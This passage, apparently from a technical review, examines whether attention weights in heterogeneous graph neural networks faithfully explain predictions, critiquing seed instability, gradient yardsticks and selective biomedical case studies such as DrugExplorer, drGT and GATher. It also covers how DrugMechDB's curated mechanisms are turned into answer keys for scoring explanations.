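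Weights that vary between runs may still be faithful, because each run may have learned to rely on different meta-paths, and its weights would then describe its own model correctly. Even the predictions can change between runs. *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that up to a third of wrongly classified nodes differed between runs that changed only the initialisation. The drug's mechanism in the body does not depend on the seed, so if the weights do, a single run is poor evidence about that mechanism, even if its weights are faithful to the model.

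A better test of faithfulness is whether the weights change along with what the model relies on. Jiang and colleagues tested this. Wang, Ji and colleagues had assumed it when they introduced HAN, writing that "obviously" a higher weight meant a more important meta-path.

### Keeping the meta-paths apart

The test needs a separate measure of how much each meta-path contributes, and explainers built for untyped graphs do not provide one. In the toy example, HAN's shared-target graph and shared-enzyme graph both link paroxetine to fluvoxamine. An explainer for untyped graphs would merge the two graphs, leaving one edge between the drugs. A high score for that edge would not show whether the shared target or the shared enzyme was responsible.

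Deleting the merged edge would not help, because it would remove both connections at once.

Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol, MetaXplain, with three conditions:

- The explainer must produce separate scores for each meta-path's graph.
- It must change each graph separately, using only edges that belong to that meta-path.
- It must measure each meta-path's contribution before the model combines them, when they could cancel, or hide one meta-path at a time.

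The protocol does not change the trained model, so it works with existing explainers. In the toy example, it could remove the shared-enzyme connection between fluvoxamine and paroxetine and keep the shared-target one.

### One correlation from 100 runs

For each test node, the main experiment computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the features of every node in its neighbourhood, separately for each meta-path. The contribution of meta-path m to the prediction for node v is the sum of the lengths of these gradients:

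cᵥₘ = Σᵤ ‖∂L / ∂xᵤₘ‖

Here L is the loss for the predicted class, and xᵤₘ is the copy of node u's features that meta-path m uses. Dividing each contribution by the total over all meta-paths gives its share. Averaging these shares over the test nodes gives a single value Sₘ for each meta-path, which can be compared with HAN's attention weight βₘ.

Jiang and colleagues trained each model with 100 seeds, which gave 100 pairs of βₘ and Sₘ. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between βₘ and Sₘ across these pairs. Each graph had two meta-paths, whose weights sum to 1 and whose shares sum to 1, so the correlation is the same for either meta-path.

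They also tested HAN-GCN, a variant that replaces the attention inside each meta-path with fixed weights computed from the graph but keeps the attention across meta-paths. The last two columns give the Spearman correlations.

| Graph | Prediction | Meta-paths link nodes by | HAN | HAN-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | a paper's research category | shared author; shared subject | 0.618 | 0.562 |
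| DBLP | an author's research area | shared paper; shared conference | 0.069 | 0.793 |
| IMDB | a film's genre | shared actor; shared director | 0.872 | 0.961 |

On IMDB, the weight closely tracks changes in the gradient-based contribution from run to run. On ACM it does so less closely, because the correlation of 0.618 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in ranks. HAN's correlation on DBLP is not significant (p = 0.50), and with 100 runs a true correlation above about 0.3 is unlikely.

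The correlation compares runs with each other, however, and someone with a single trained model needs to know whether the two measures agree within that run. These invented results for one of two meta-paths show the difference:

| Run | Attention, model A | Contribution, model A | Attention, model B | Contribution, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
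| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Model A has a correlation of 1, although in every run the meta-path gets most of the attention and makes the smaller contribution. Model B has a correlation of 0, although the meta-path ranks first on both measures in every run. HAN's result on DBLP could therefore mean that attention points to the wrong meta-path, or that the runs hardly differ and the remaining variation is noise.

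### What the inner attention may do on DBLP

Jiang and colleagues suggest that HAN's inner attention can partly substitute for the meta-path weights. It can select useful neighbours within a meta-path, making that meta-path matter even when its weight is low. In DBLP there are many neighbours to select from, because the conference meta-path links an author to everyone who has published at the same conference.

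A small calculation shows how this could disturb the correlation. Suppose a meta-path has two neighbours with one-number features x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and its output is

β(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂).

If the inner weights α₁ and α₂ are fixed and sum to 1, the gradients are βα₁ and βα₂. They add up to β, so the contribution matches the meta-path weight exactly. With inner attention, changing x₁ also changes α₁ and α₂. If each neighbour's attention score is its feature, the inner weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the gradients are 1.09β and −0.09β. Their absolute values add up to 1.18β.

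The extra 18% depends on the inner attention's parameters, which differ between seeds. If β barely changed between runs, a disturbance of that size could change the ranking. HAN-GCN removes this disturbance, although other parameters still vary.

HAN performs about as well without its inner attention on two benchmarks. In *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2022) removed it and averaged the results over 20 runs. Macro-F1 went from 92.59 to 92.75 on DBLP and from 90.30 to 90.61 on ACM. The inner attention weights could therefore vary with the seed without much effect on accuracy.

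This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the inner attention did not improve the correlation on ACM. Yang and colleagues also noticed that Simple-HGN, another attention model, tends to learn similar weights for all neighbours within a relation. If HAN does the same on DBLP, its inner attention can't interfere as much. Comparing the inner weights across the 100 DBLP runs would help to settle this.

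### Forcing the weights

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the learned meta-path weights, apparently without retraining the models. They put all the weight on the first meta-path, all of it on the second, or half on each, and measured macro-F1 over five runs.

On ACM and DBLP, putting all the weight on the better meta-path scored nearly as well as the learned weights, while putting it all on the worse one scored substantially lower. So the two meta-paths on DBLP differ in usefulness, and HAN can at least use the better one with its learned weights. This makes it more plausible that most runs on DBLP favour the same meta-path and differ only by noise, which would explain the low correlation.

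On IMDB, HAN-GCN put nearly all its weight on one meta-path, but weighting the meta-paths equally scored better. The weights closely tracked the gradient-based measure of what the model relied on, with the highest correlation of any model and graph (0.961), but the model relied on the wrong balance of meta-paths. Someone who read the weights as a finding about films would have concluded that one meta-path was nearly useless, when it held information the model had failed to use.

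A second experiment on IMDB supports the same conclusion. Keeping only the nodes with the largest gradients lowered HAN-GCN's score, but retraining on the reduced graph restored the score and sometimes raised it above the original model's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the pruning removed noise.

The same could happen in drug repurposing. A weight near zero on "drugs that share a side effect" might correctly show that a model does not use side effects, even if side effects are informative.

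Equal weights are not usually better, though. When Yang and colleagues removed HAN's attention across meta-paths, macro-F1 fell from 92.59 to 92.19 on DBLP and from 90.30 to 89.78 on ACM. They call this attention "essential", which seems too strong for a drop of about half a point.

### How good is the yardstick?

The gradient-based contribution depends partly on the attention weight, because HAN's β multiplies each meta-path's embedding and therefore every gradient that passes through it. If two meta-paths were otherwise identical and had weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their shares of the contribution would also be 0.9 and 0.1. This dependence alone produces some correlation, which makes the high values on IMDB less impressive and the value near zero on DBLP more surprising.

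Gradients are also an explainer in their own right, and they don't work equally well everywhere. Jiang and colleagues compared removing the nodes with the largest gradients with removing random nodes, using the same deletion score as for GNNExplainer (higher means more disruption):

| Model and graph | Largest gradients | Random nodes |
|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| HAN, DBLP | 8.8 | 2.0 |
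| HAN, IMDB | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| HAN-GCN, ACM | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| HAN-GCN, DBLP | 7.2 | 6.4 |

For HAN-GCN on DBLP, the gradients were barely better than chance. In the test that kept only the selected nodes, gradient-based and random selection both scored 93.6 for preserving predictions. So removing the inner attention seems to restore agreement (a correlation of 0.793), but only with a measure that could hardly tell important nodes from random ones in this model.

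The total for each meta-path could be right even if the nodes within it are poorly ranked. A good check would be to repeat the 100 runs with a different measure. GNNShap did better on this model and graph, scoring 11.6 against 6.6 for random edges. The protocol also allows researchers to hide a whole meta-path and measure the change in output. Jiang and colleagues say that their correlation measures "consistency, not necessarily correctness".

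The results of post-hoc explainers also vary with the seed. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* describes five runs of a graph network that predicts antibiotic resistance in the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. GNNExplainer picked the 50 most important genes or nodes in each run, using ten resistant genomes that all five models had classified correctly. On average, two lists shared about 24 entries, and 19 entries appeared in all five. Since the models made the same predictions for these genomes, the differences between lists must come from the models' internal workings or from randomness in the explainer.

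None of the three graphs in the 100-seed study is biomedical, and the task was node classification rather than link prediction. The problem is also simpler than it would be for drugs, because with only two meta-paths a single number describes how the model divides its attention. A drug model might have separate meta-paths for shared targets, enzymes, side effects and indications, many of which link the same drugs. Weight could then shift between overlapping meta-paths from run to run with little effect on the predictions, so the weights might well be less stable than on ACM or IMDB.

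### Repeated runs and rival designs in biomedicine

Biomedical papers often report how much accuracy varies between runs or data splits but rarely compare the weights across them. *Heterogeneous network drug-target interaction prediction model based on graph wavelet transform* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GHCDTI, a model that predicts which proteins a drug binds. Its main graph has 708 drugs, 1,512 proteins, 5,603 diseases and 4,192 side effects.

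For proteins, GHCDTI combines three kinds of path: direct links between proteins, two proteins linked by a drug, and two proteins linked by a pair of drugs. It weights them with semantic attention, which uses essentially the same formula as HAN's meta-path attention. Dai and colleagues replaced this module with four other attention designs, keeping everything else fixed:

| Attention design | AUROC | AUPRC |
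|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.966 ± 0.016 | 0.888 ± 0.018 |
| Scaled dot-product | 0.959 ± 0.015 | 0.885 ± 0.012 |
| Gated | 0.958 ± 0.017 | 0.884 ± 0.015 |
| Multi-head | 0.958 ± 0.009 | 0.883 ± 0.004 |
| Similarity-based | 0.955 ± 0.013 | 0.883 ± 0.006 |

The best and worst AUROC differ by 0.011, which is less than the variation within most of the five designs. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one design's weights as the biological explanation, although Dai and colleagues take the top row as evidence for semantic attention. The comparison covers only accuracy, so the designs may have learned similar weights or very different ones.

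The biological interpretation of the weights in GHCDTI is also weakly supported. Dai and colleagues plot attention over 128 dimensions for each type of node. For proteins, the first dimension has a weight of 0.56 and the rest decline gradually. They interpret this as the model capturing "essential structural motifs", although a dimension of an embedding is not a motif. The proteins' 128 input features come from principal component analysis, which orders its outputs by how much variation they capture. If the plot shows those dimensions, the decline may partly reflect that ordering. This is only a possibility, because the drugs' features come from the same method and show no such decline. Retraining with other seeds would at least show whether the pattern repeats.

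Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable high-order knowledge graph neural network for predicting synthetic lethality*, compared weights between runs. Two genes are synthetically lethal if a cell survives losing either one but dies when it loses both, which makes such pairs attractive targets for cancer drugs. The knowledge graph has 54,012 nodes, 2,233,172 edges and 27 relations.

The DGIB4SL paper plots the distribution of edge weights for one gene pair, ACTR10 and PELO, across three training seeds. In KG4SL, an earlier attention model, the distribution changed noticeably between seeds. DGIB4SL learns a probability of keeping each edge instead of using attention, and its three distributions largely overlapped.

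This is direct evidence from a typed biomedical graph, but it covers only one pair and three seeds, and the researchers were comparing a rival model with their own. The plots show how many edges have each weight but don't identify the edges, so two runs could have identical distributions and highlight entirely different genes. Two runs could also have different distributions and highlight the same genes, because the KG4SL weights were unnormalised and softmax ignores a shift common to all scores.

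When Chen and colleagues replaced DGIB4SL's training objective with an attention mechanism, its accuracy stayed comparable. As with GHCDTI, this shows that models with different methods of explanation can predict about equally well.

### Repeatable weights can still mislead

Weights can be made more repeatable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that averaging a text model's parameters during training made its attention vary less between seeds. Neil and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.9 between runs of their biomedical model, which the next section discusses.

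But explanations can be repeatable without reflecting the model. *GRAFT* (2026) measured how much the features selected to explain a graph network overlapped between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only 0.11 for a GAT on one citation network, whereas picking the most frequent features without looking at the model gave 1.

In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, Ali (2026) trained a GAT to distinguish 39 people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 37 without it, using gene activity in their blood. The graph linked genes whose activity rose and fell together or whose proteins interact. Ali trained the model on five different splits of the data, so the runs differed in their training sets as well as their random numbers, and looked for genes that attention highlighted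 repeatedly.

Several of the most consistently highlighted genes correlated with markers of many unrelated blood cell types. Ali suspects a technical cause, such as the total amount of RNA in each sample. If so, a gene could be highlighted in every split because the same measurement problem affects all the data.

Attention also ranked genes differently from two other measures of importance. Permutation importance is the accuracy lost when one gene's values are shuffled between people, and SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs. The rank correlation with attention was −0.35 for permutation importance and −0.22 for SHAP, so genes with more attention tended to matter less to the output. The two measures were only weakly correlated with each other (0.27).

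The comparison is limited because all the nodes were genes and the model may have learned little about ADHD. Its AUROC was 0.644, against an average of 0.613 for models trained on shuffled diagnoses, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Even a model that has learned almost nothing about ADHD produces attention weights that rank some genes above others.

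## Published case studies that read weights as biology

In biomedical papers, researchers often support a claim about attention with a case study. They choose a drug or disease, list the edges with the largest weights, and look for publications that could explain them.

Authors can easily find published support for highly weighted edges if they choose which examples to show. Suppose one gene in 20 has a publication connecting it to a given drug. A list of five random genes then contains at least one such gene with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. If an author has random lists for 100 drugs, about 23 of them will contain a gene with published support. A case study is therefore weak evidence unless the authors also checked edges with small weights, or random ones, and found less support for them.

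### One free weight per edge

Neil, Briody and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Inference on Noisy Knowledge Graphs*, checked both ends of the ranking. They worked at BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company whose knowledge graph combined curated databases with relations that software had extracted from scientific articles. Because such software makes mistakes, they wanted a model that would learn to ignore false edges.

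Their weights do not come from the embeddings, as GAT's do. Each edge has its own free parameter ĉ, and the model divides its absolute value by the total over all edges of the receiving node, whatever their relation:

weight of edge j = |ĉⱼ| / Σₖ |ĉₖ|

Every ĉ starts at 1, so a disease with four edges begins with four weights of 0.25. If training shrinks one ĉ to 0.1 and leaves the others at 1, that edge's weight falls to 0.032 and the other three weights each rise to 0.323. A false edge adds irrelevant numbers to the disease's embedding, which makes known facts harder to predict, so training tends to shrink that edge's ĉ.

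Attention helps more when the graph contains false facts to filter out. On FB15k-237, a general-knowledge graph, attention raised the share of test questions with the right answer in the top ten only from 47.5% to 48.2%. When Neil and colleagues kept half of the facts and added an equal number of false ones, attention raised that share from 21.4% to 35.6%.

They then trained the model on a biomedical graph with 708,000 edges and examined the gene–disease relations extracted from text. The weights from two runs with different random starting values had a Pearson correlation of 0.9. A blinded manual check of the 10% of edges with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest found that extraction errors were three times as common among the edges with the smallest weights.

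The third check used Open Targets, a platform that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. Edges with a weight below 0.1 were four times as likely to have a low Open Targets score as edges with a weight above 0.9 (p = 6 × 10⁻²⁸). These thresholds probably apply to the parameters before normalisation, since a normalised weight can exceed 0.9 only at a node with almost no other useful edges.

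Of the four cases in this section, this one gives the best evidence that attention weights can reflect something real about an edge. The people who judged the edges did not know the weights, and they also judged edges that the model had learned to ignore. The Open Targets scores came from outside the model, although they probably rest on some of the same publications as the graph. The study did not compare the weights with the number of articles that report each relation, a count that might have exposed many of the same errors without a neural network.

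The weights track how reliable an edge is, though, and a reliable edge need not belong to a mechanism. The edge between fluvoxamine and CYP2D6, for example, is correct, so a good filter should keep it whether or not it is part of the mechanism.

In the example Neil and colleagues chose, cystic fibrosis, the six edges with the largest weights all led to drugs. Two, denufosol and ivacaftor, are specific to the disease, and the other four are antibiotics for the infections that come with it. CFTR, the gene whose mutations cause cystic fibrosis, was not among the six. The graph almost certainly had an edge between the disease and CFTR, because one of its sources was OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. The training task may explain the ranking. Neil and colleagues note that the relations a model learns to predict typically receive larger weights, and drug treatment was presumably one of them.

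The six edges with the lowest weights came from extraction errors or weak evidence. Two of them led to the genes ABCC6 and ABCA12, which an article had merely listed in the same sentence as cystic fibrosis. A curator could use a list of low-weight edges to clean the database.

Their other example, the gene PPARG as a drug target for rheumatoid arthritis, does not rely on the weights. They hid this known link during training, then removed the edges around PPARG and arthritis one at a time and recorded how the score changed. The edge that most supported the prediction linked PPARG to E2F4, a gene with a similar activity pattern. The biological argument for this edge is weak because it relies on E2F4 belonging to the same family as a gene implicated in arthritis.

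The edge that counted most against the prediction linked arthritis to the drug target PPP3CC, which Neil and colleagues describe as a gene associated with schizophrenia. But PPP3CC encodes part of calcineurin, the enzyme that ciclosporin blocks, and doctors prescribe ciclosporin for severe rheumatoid arthritis. Removing edges may correctly measure their effect on the model's prediction, but known biology could have been cited to explain either a positive or a negative effect.

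### From weights to paths

Wang and colleagues used attention to select whole paths in DrugExplorer, a 2021 tool. Its screenshot shows KCNH2 and CYP2D6 beside fluvoxamine. The model scores each edge with matrices specific to its relation, much as the additive version of R-GAT does, and applies one softmax over all of a node's neighbours. Wang and colleagues write that the trained model's score eᵢⱼ "indicates the relevance of drug i for disease j".

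The attention score e cannot represent a drug's relevance to a disease in a predicted pair, because the model computes e only along edges in the graph. A new use for a drug is by definition a missing edge. In the toy graph, fluvoxamine has a score for the serotonin transporter and one for CYP2D6, but none for OCD. Someone could put the embeddings of fluvoxamine and OCD into the formula anyway, but the model would not have used the resulting number to make its prediction. The decoder's output p represents the drug's relevance.

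Even where the edge exists, as between paroxetine and OCD, e can be interpreted only relative to the scores of the other neighbours because of the softmax. The mistake may come from the notation, since i and j stand for a drug and a disease in the formula for p but for any two neighbours in the formula for e.

For their case study, Wang and colleagues chose Alzheimer's disease. The largest cluster of predicted drugs consisted of diabetes drugs such as repaglinide. They cite earlier research in which diabetes treatment went with a lower risk of dementia. That supports the prediction for the class of drugs, but not any particular path. The published paths are these:

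| Drug | Path to Alzheimer's disease | Role of the first protein |
|---|---|---|
| repaglinide | PPARG | recorded target |
| repaglinide | CYP2C8, ibuprofen, BCL2 | enzyme that breaks the drug down |
| nateglinide | SLC22A6, ibuprofen, BCL2 | drug transporter |
| tolbutamide | SLCO2B1, ibuprofen, BCL2 | drug transporter |
| pergolide | HTR2B, nucleoplasm, PPARG | serotonin receptor |
| pergolide | HTR2B, focal-onset seizure, CHRNA7 | serotonin receptor |

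The direct path through PPARG looks most like a mechanism, but repaglinide lowers blood sugar by closing potassium channels in the pancreas. PPARG is better known as the target of the glitazones, a different class of diabetes drugs.

The paths through ibuprofen are less convincing. Wang and colleagues write that the model predicted repaglinide partly because it shares a target with ibuprofen, and their figure labels CYP2C8 as a drug target. CYP2C8 is a liver enzyme that breaks repaglinide down. Treating it as a target is the same confusion as reading CYP2D6 as the reason fluvoxamine relieves OCD, and it happened even though the graph had separate relations for enzymes and targets. The path also goes from ibuprofen to BCL2 rather than to COX, the enzyme ibuprofen inhibits to relieve pain.

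One of pergolide's paths runs through the nucleoplasm, the material inside the cell nucleus. Thousands of proteins occur there, so sharing that location is weak evidence that two of them are related.

The word "because" also implies faithfulness, meaning that the path affected the model's score for repaglinide. Wang and colleagues do not report testing this by removing the path and scoring the drug again. Users of the tool cannot check the low-weight edges either, because it displays only the top ten neighbours at one step and the top five at two. Random paths might have looked just as plausible. Some drugs and diseases are connected by more than ten thousand paths, so at least ten would look sensible even if only one in a thousand did.

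The case study is weakest in its treatment of contrary evidence. Pergolide belongs to a cluster of Parkinson's drugs that Wang and colleagues call anticholinergic, and they cite a study with evidence against giving such drugs to people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They argue that the finding still reflects the model's ability to identify unknown associations. If evidence of either benefit or harm counts in the model's favour, the case study could not have failed. The cited study also may not apply to pergolide, which mimics dopamine and is not an anticholinergic.

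Wang and colleagues add that such cases can help users find wrong predictions, and they planned studies with scientists. A group that included some of them later ran such a study for TxGNN.

### Five genes for every drug

*drGAT* (Inoue, Lee and colleagues, 2024) checked every drug in a dataset of 269 drugs that damage DNA, which leaves less room for choosing examples. Its model predicts whether a cancer cell line is sensitive to a drug. The graph has three node types (drugs, cell lines and genes), and its edges record which cell lines respond to which drugs, which genes are active in which cell lines, and which genes encode known drug targets.

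For each drug, they took the five genes with the largest attention weights and searched PubMed for abstracts that mention both the drug and the gene. They found at least one such abstract for 165 of the 1,345 drug-gene pairs, or 12%. They also note that TOP1 kept a large weight for irinotecan and topotecan, two drugs that block the enzyme it encodes. Some of these target links were already edges in the input graph, so the model did not have to infer them.

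In *drGT*, Inoue, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced GAT with a Transformer-style layer and extended the check to 976 drugs and 2,489 genes. Attention can rank only pairs joined by an edge, and most drug–gene pairs have none. For the interpretation, the researchers connected every drug to every gene, with an edge value of 1 for known targets and 0.5 for all other pairs.

An earlier version of *drGT* explains this choice. Leaving the unknown links at 0 gave an AUROC 4.7% higher on average, but the attention then concentrated on known targets. So the published weights come from a less accurate variant, which the researchers chose because its attention spread to more genes. Those weights might be acceptable for generating ideas, but they are a poor basis for explaining the predictions of the more accurate variant.

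The results for the top five genes per drug were:

| Group of pairs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,880 | 100% |
| Known targets | 211 | 4.3% of all pairs |
| Any pair with a PubMed abstract | 356 | 7.3% of all pairs |
| New pairs with a PubMed abstract | 182 | 3.9% of 4,669 new pairs |

The much higher figure in the abstract of *drGT*, 36.9%, is the share of known links that the model recovered (211 of 572). The abstract incorrectly describes it as the share of predicted links that match established targets. Only 191 of the drugs have any known target, so a fairer figure for the predictions would be 211 of the 955 predicted pairs that involve those drugs, or 22%.

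This is still far better than chance, since five random genes per drug would recover about 572 × 5 / 2,489 = 1.1 of the known links. But the model received those links as input, with twice the edge value of all the others. Their high rank shows that attention responded to the edge value. Showing more would require a test with targets hidden from the model.

The abstract also reports support for 63.7% of links, but almost all of that support comes from another model. Inoue and colleagues ran DeepPurpose, which predicts from chemical structure and protein sequence whether a drug binds a protein. It could assess 3,826 of the new pairs, and 2,436 of these had support from DeepPurpose or PubMed. DeepPurpose was the only support for 2,263 of them. The other 173, or 4.5% of the assessed pairs, had support in PubMed.

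The share of new drug-gene pairs that DeepPurpose supports is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would support a random gene, and Inoue and colleagues do not report that rate. It may be high, because support was almost as common for drugs that target DNA (60.3% of new pairs) as for drugs that block kinases, a family of enzymes (65.6%). Many DNA-targeting drugs react with DNA itself, so far fewer of their top genes should encode a protein that the drug binds.

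The PubMed check has no random baseline either. An abstract can mention a drug and a gene without linking them, as the false edges around cystic fibrosis show. A list of heavily studied cancer genes might have produced more hits than the genes selected by attention weight. Inoue and colleagues did not look up the genes with the smallest weights, although they could have done so automatically with the same search.

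They then chose five kinase inhibitors to discuss. The best result is the link between vemurafenib and DDR2, because an earlier laboratory study had found that vemurafenib reduces this protein's activity to less than 30%. The other matches meet looser standards. ETS1 counts as a match for nilotinib because the drug lowers the gene's activity, and PIK3C3 counts as a match for erlotinib because blocking the protein makes some breast cancer cells more sensitive to the drug. If a gene can match because the drug inhibits its protein, because it responds to the drug, or because it changes the response, some match is likely for almost any gene that cancer researchers have studied.

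SLC43A3 appears in the top five for four of the five drugs. Of these, erlotinib and gefitinib both block the protein EGFR, but dovitinib and vemurafenib have other main targets. Inoue and colleagues suggest that the gene may reveal something the drugs have in common. The model could equally give the gene a large weight for most drugs. Counting how often it appears in the top five across all 976 drugs would settle this.

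In a broader analysis, Inoue and colleagues tested whether the top 100 genes for each drug included unusually many members of any of 50 standard gene sets, such as genes involved in cell death. At least one set was overrepresented for 768 of the 976 drugs. However, the 2,489 genes in the graph were the 10% whose activity varied most between cell lines, plus known drug targets. If the test compared the top 100 with all human genes, 100 genes drawn at random from these 2,489 might also have shown an overrepresented set. A fair control would run the same test on such random draws.

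All of these weights also come from one model trained on one split of the data. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the model gives no clear mechanistic description of how genes influence drug response.

### Explanations of drugs that succeeded

GATher predicts how far a drug target will get in clinical trials for a disease. Narganes-Carlon and colleagues interpreted it with two tools, only one of which uses attention. The first tool is the model's relation weights. The largest weights belonged to relations that connect genes to the drugs acting on them, to diseases through mutations in tumours, to animal models and to gene functions. Relations between genes had the smallest weights.

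Narganes-Carlon and colleagues read the high weights on literature and animal models as a sign of biological significance, since other target-finding platforms also give weight to this evidence. But this agreement may only mean that the model and the platforms use the same data. Drug–gene edges may get a large weight simply because a gene that some drug already acts on is more likely to enter another trial, whether or not it contributes to the disease.

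GATher's attention weights for gene functions and gene–disease links were higher in the one-layer model than in the two-layer model, so the weights are not a fixed property of the relations. Retraining GATher without a high-weight relation would show whether its predictions depend on that relation.

Because the relation weights are the same for every gene and disease, they cannot explain a single prediction. For that, Narganes-Carlon and colleagues used integrated gradients, a post-hoc explainer. It moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its real value, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the input. They published the results for four pairs:

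| Target | Disease | Drug | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH1 | acute myeloid leukaemia | ivosidenib | 2018 |
| SOST | osteoporosis | romosozumab | 2019 |
| ACLY | high cholesterol | bempedoic acid | 2020 |
| TSLP | asthma | tezepelumab | 2021 |

The explanations look sensible. For ACLY, the highlighted nodes include the production of cholesterol and of acetyl-CoA, one of cholesterol's building blocks. But the researchers chose all four examples from a list of successful first-in-class drugs after those drugs had been approved, so a biologist already knew what a good explanation would contain.

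They also had a list of "siren" targets, genes that looked promising and then failed repeatedly in trials, but published no explanations for them. One was CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. An explanation for CETP and high cholesterol would very probably highlight cholesterol processes too. If it looked as good as the one for ACLY, an explanation's plausibility would not help predict whether a drug will work.

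Each figure also shows only the 20 nodes with the highest attributions, so a reader cannot check what the explainer ranked low. The researchers left out drug nodes to concentrate on biology, so a reader could not tell from these figures if the model relied heavily on existing drugs for a target.

In all four figures, an edge from the literature connects the target directly to the disease, so the model started from pairs that articles already mentioned together. For SOST, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published trial results for romosozumab in October 2017, shortly before the training data ended. The leukaemia figure also highlights CAB39, CD5L and SUGT1, but the only comment on them is that they give further insight into IDH1's network. Highlighted nodes with no obvious explanation deserve at least as much attention as the familiar ones. A comparison with random or highly connected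 neighbours would have shown how much the explainer added.

Narganes-Carlon and colleagues list visualising attention weights as future work. GATher's four explanations are therefore not evidence for or against reading attention as biology, even though they come from a graph attention network.

### Sixty studies of drug interactions

*Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* (Reza, Kader and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these gaps are common. This systematic review examined 60 studies published between January 2021 and March 2026. Many of the models use attention over atoms, neighbouring drugs, relations or types of data, but only "a limited number" of the studies compared the resulting explanations with known targets, enzymes, pathways, side effects or expert knowledge.

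Only three of the 60 studies reviewed explicitly addressed data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training. Leakage can affect explanations as well as accuracy. When the same drug appears in both the training and test pairs, a model can learn which drugs tend to have many recorded interactions, and its attention weights may then reflect that pattern instead of pharmacology.

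Reza and colleagues conclude that attention can suggest hypotheses but does not establish a mechanism. They ask researchers to remove the highlighted features and measure the effect, to involve experts, and to report failed explanations as well as successful ones. Reporting failures would do the most to correct the selective choice of examples, and it would take almost no extra work because the researchers already have the weights for every drug in the dataset.

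Attention weights should be easier to compare with known mechanisms for drug interactions than for drug repurposing. Two drugs often interact because one blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other. For those pairs, a large weight on CYP3A4 or CYP2D6 can point to the mechanism, and pharmacologists have already recorded which drugs these enzymes process.

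## Comparison with curated drug mechanisms

In a case study, researchers can decide what counts as support after seeing the weights. Comparing explanations with mechanisms that curators recorded beforehand prevents this. Several groups have scored their models' explanations against DrugMechDB, a database of such mechanisms.

### How curators write a mechanism

Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues took their drug–disease pairs from DrugCentral, a drug database. For each pair, a curator reads a prose description of how the drug works, usually from the drug database DrugBank or a similar website, Inxight Drugs, and rewrites it as a chain of typed nodes and directed edges. Curators may also use review articles and well-sourced Wikipedia pages, but not papers that report new experiments, because they want knowledge that someone has already vetted. The first complete version has 5,666 paths for 4,583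 pairs, which cover 1,580 drugs and 744 diseases. It has 32,249 edges, or about seven per pair.

DrugMechDB's *Curation Guide* states that finding the best path "can be a subjective task". A path should usually start with the drug acting on a protein and have about three to seven links. Two links, from drug to target to disease, rarely give enough context. Curators keep only one of several chains that express the same thing, and use branches for drugs whose separate actions combine. If no reasonable source describes a mechanism, they enter a single "treats" link from the drug to the disease.

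The guide also has a consistency check. An edge that increases something counts as +1, and an edge that decreases something counts as −1. The product of these values along a path from drug to disease should be −1, because a treatment is supposed to reduce the disease.

### The entry for imatinib

Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer driven by BCR-ABL, an overactive protein that results from the fusion of two genes. The record on Su Lab's website has seven nodes and seven edges:

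| From | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| imatinib | BCR-ABL | −1 |
| BCR-ABL | serine/threonine kinase activity | +1 |
| serine/threonine kinase activity | Rho protein signalling | +1 |
| Rho protein signalling | cell proliferation | +1 |
| Rho protein signalling | apoptosis (programmed cell death) | −1 |
| cell proliferation | chronic myeloid leukaemia | +1 |
| apoptosis | chronic myeloid leukaemia | −1 |

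The path splits after Rho signalling. The edge signs multiply to −1 on both routes, since the route through proliferation has one negative edge and the route through apoptosis has three. By this account, imatinib reduces cancer cell division and increases cancer cell death.

The curated mechanism for imatinib does not include CYP3A4, the main enzyme that breaks the drug down. An explanation that highlighted CYP3A4 would therefore score lower, which is appropriate in a test of mechanism.

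The record also seems to contain a mistake. NCATS, the US research centre behind Inxight Drugs, describes BCR-ABL as a tyrosine kinase, and imatinib blocks its kinase activity. An explanation that correctly highlighted tyrosine kinase activity would therefore be wrong according to the record.

### From a path to an answer key

To score an explanation, researchers match the record's nodes to nodes in their own graph, then label each edge positive if it belongs to the curated path and negative otherwise. Suppose the graph around imatinib and leukaemia has 200 edges and four match the record. The explainer scores every edge, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen one of the four positives outranks a randomly chosen one of the 196 negatives.

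Even with an AUROC of 0.9, about 20 negatives outrank a typical curated edge, so a figure showing the top ten edges might contain no curated edges. The hit rate at K, which is the share of curated edges that rank in the top K, is closer to what a reader of such a figure sees. If two of the four curated edges are in the top ten, the hit rate at 10 is 0.5.

Both measures test whether an explanation matches the biology, not whether it is faithful.

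### Masks that look for paths

GNNExplainer's edge masks can highlight scattered edges that don't connect the drug to the disease. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an explainer for link prediction on typed graphs that returns connecting paths. It first repeatedly removes nodes with fewer than k neighbours. In the toy graph with fluvoxamine, this removes nothing if k is 2 and everything if k is 3.

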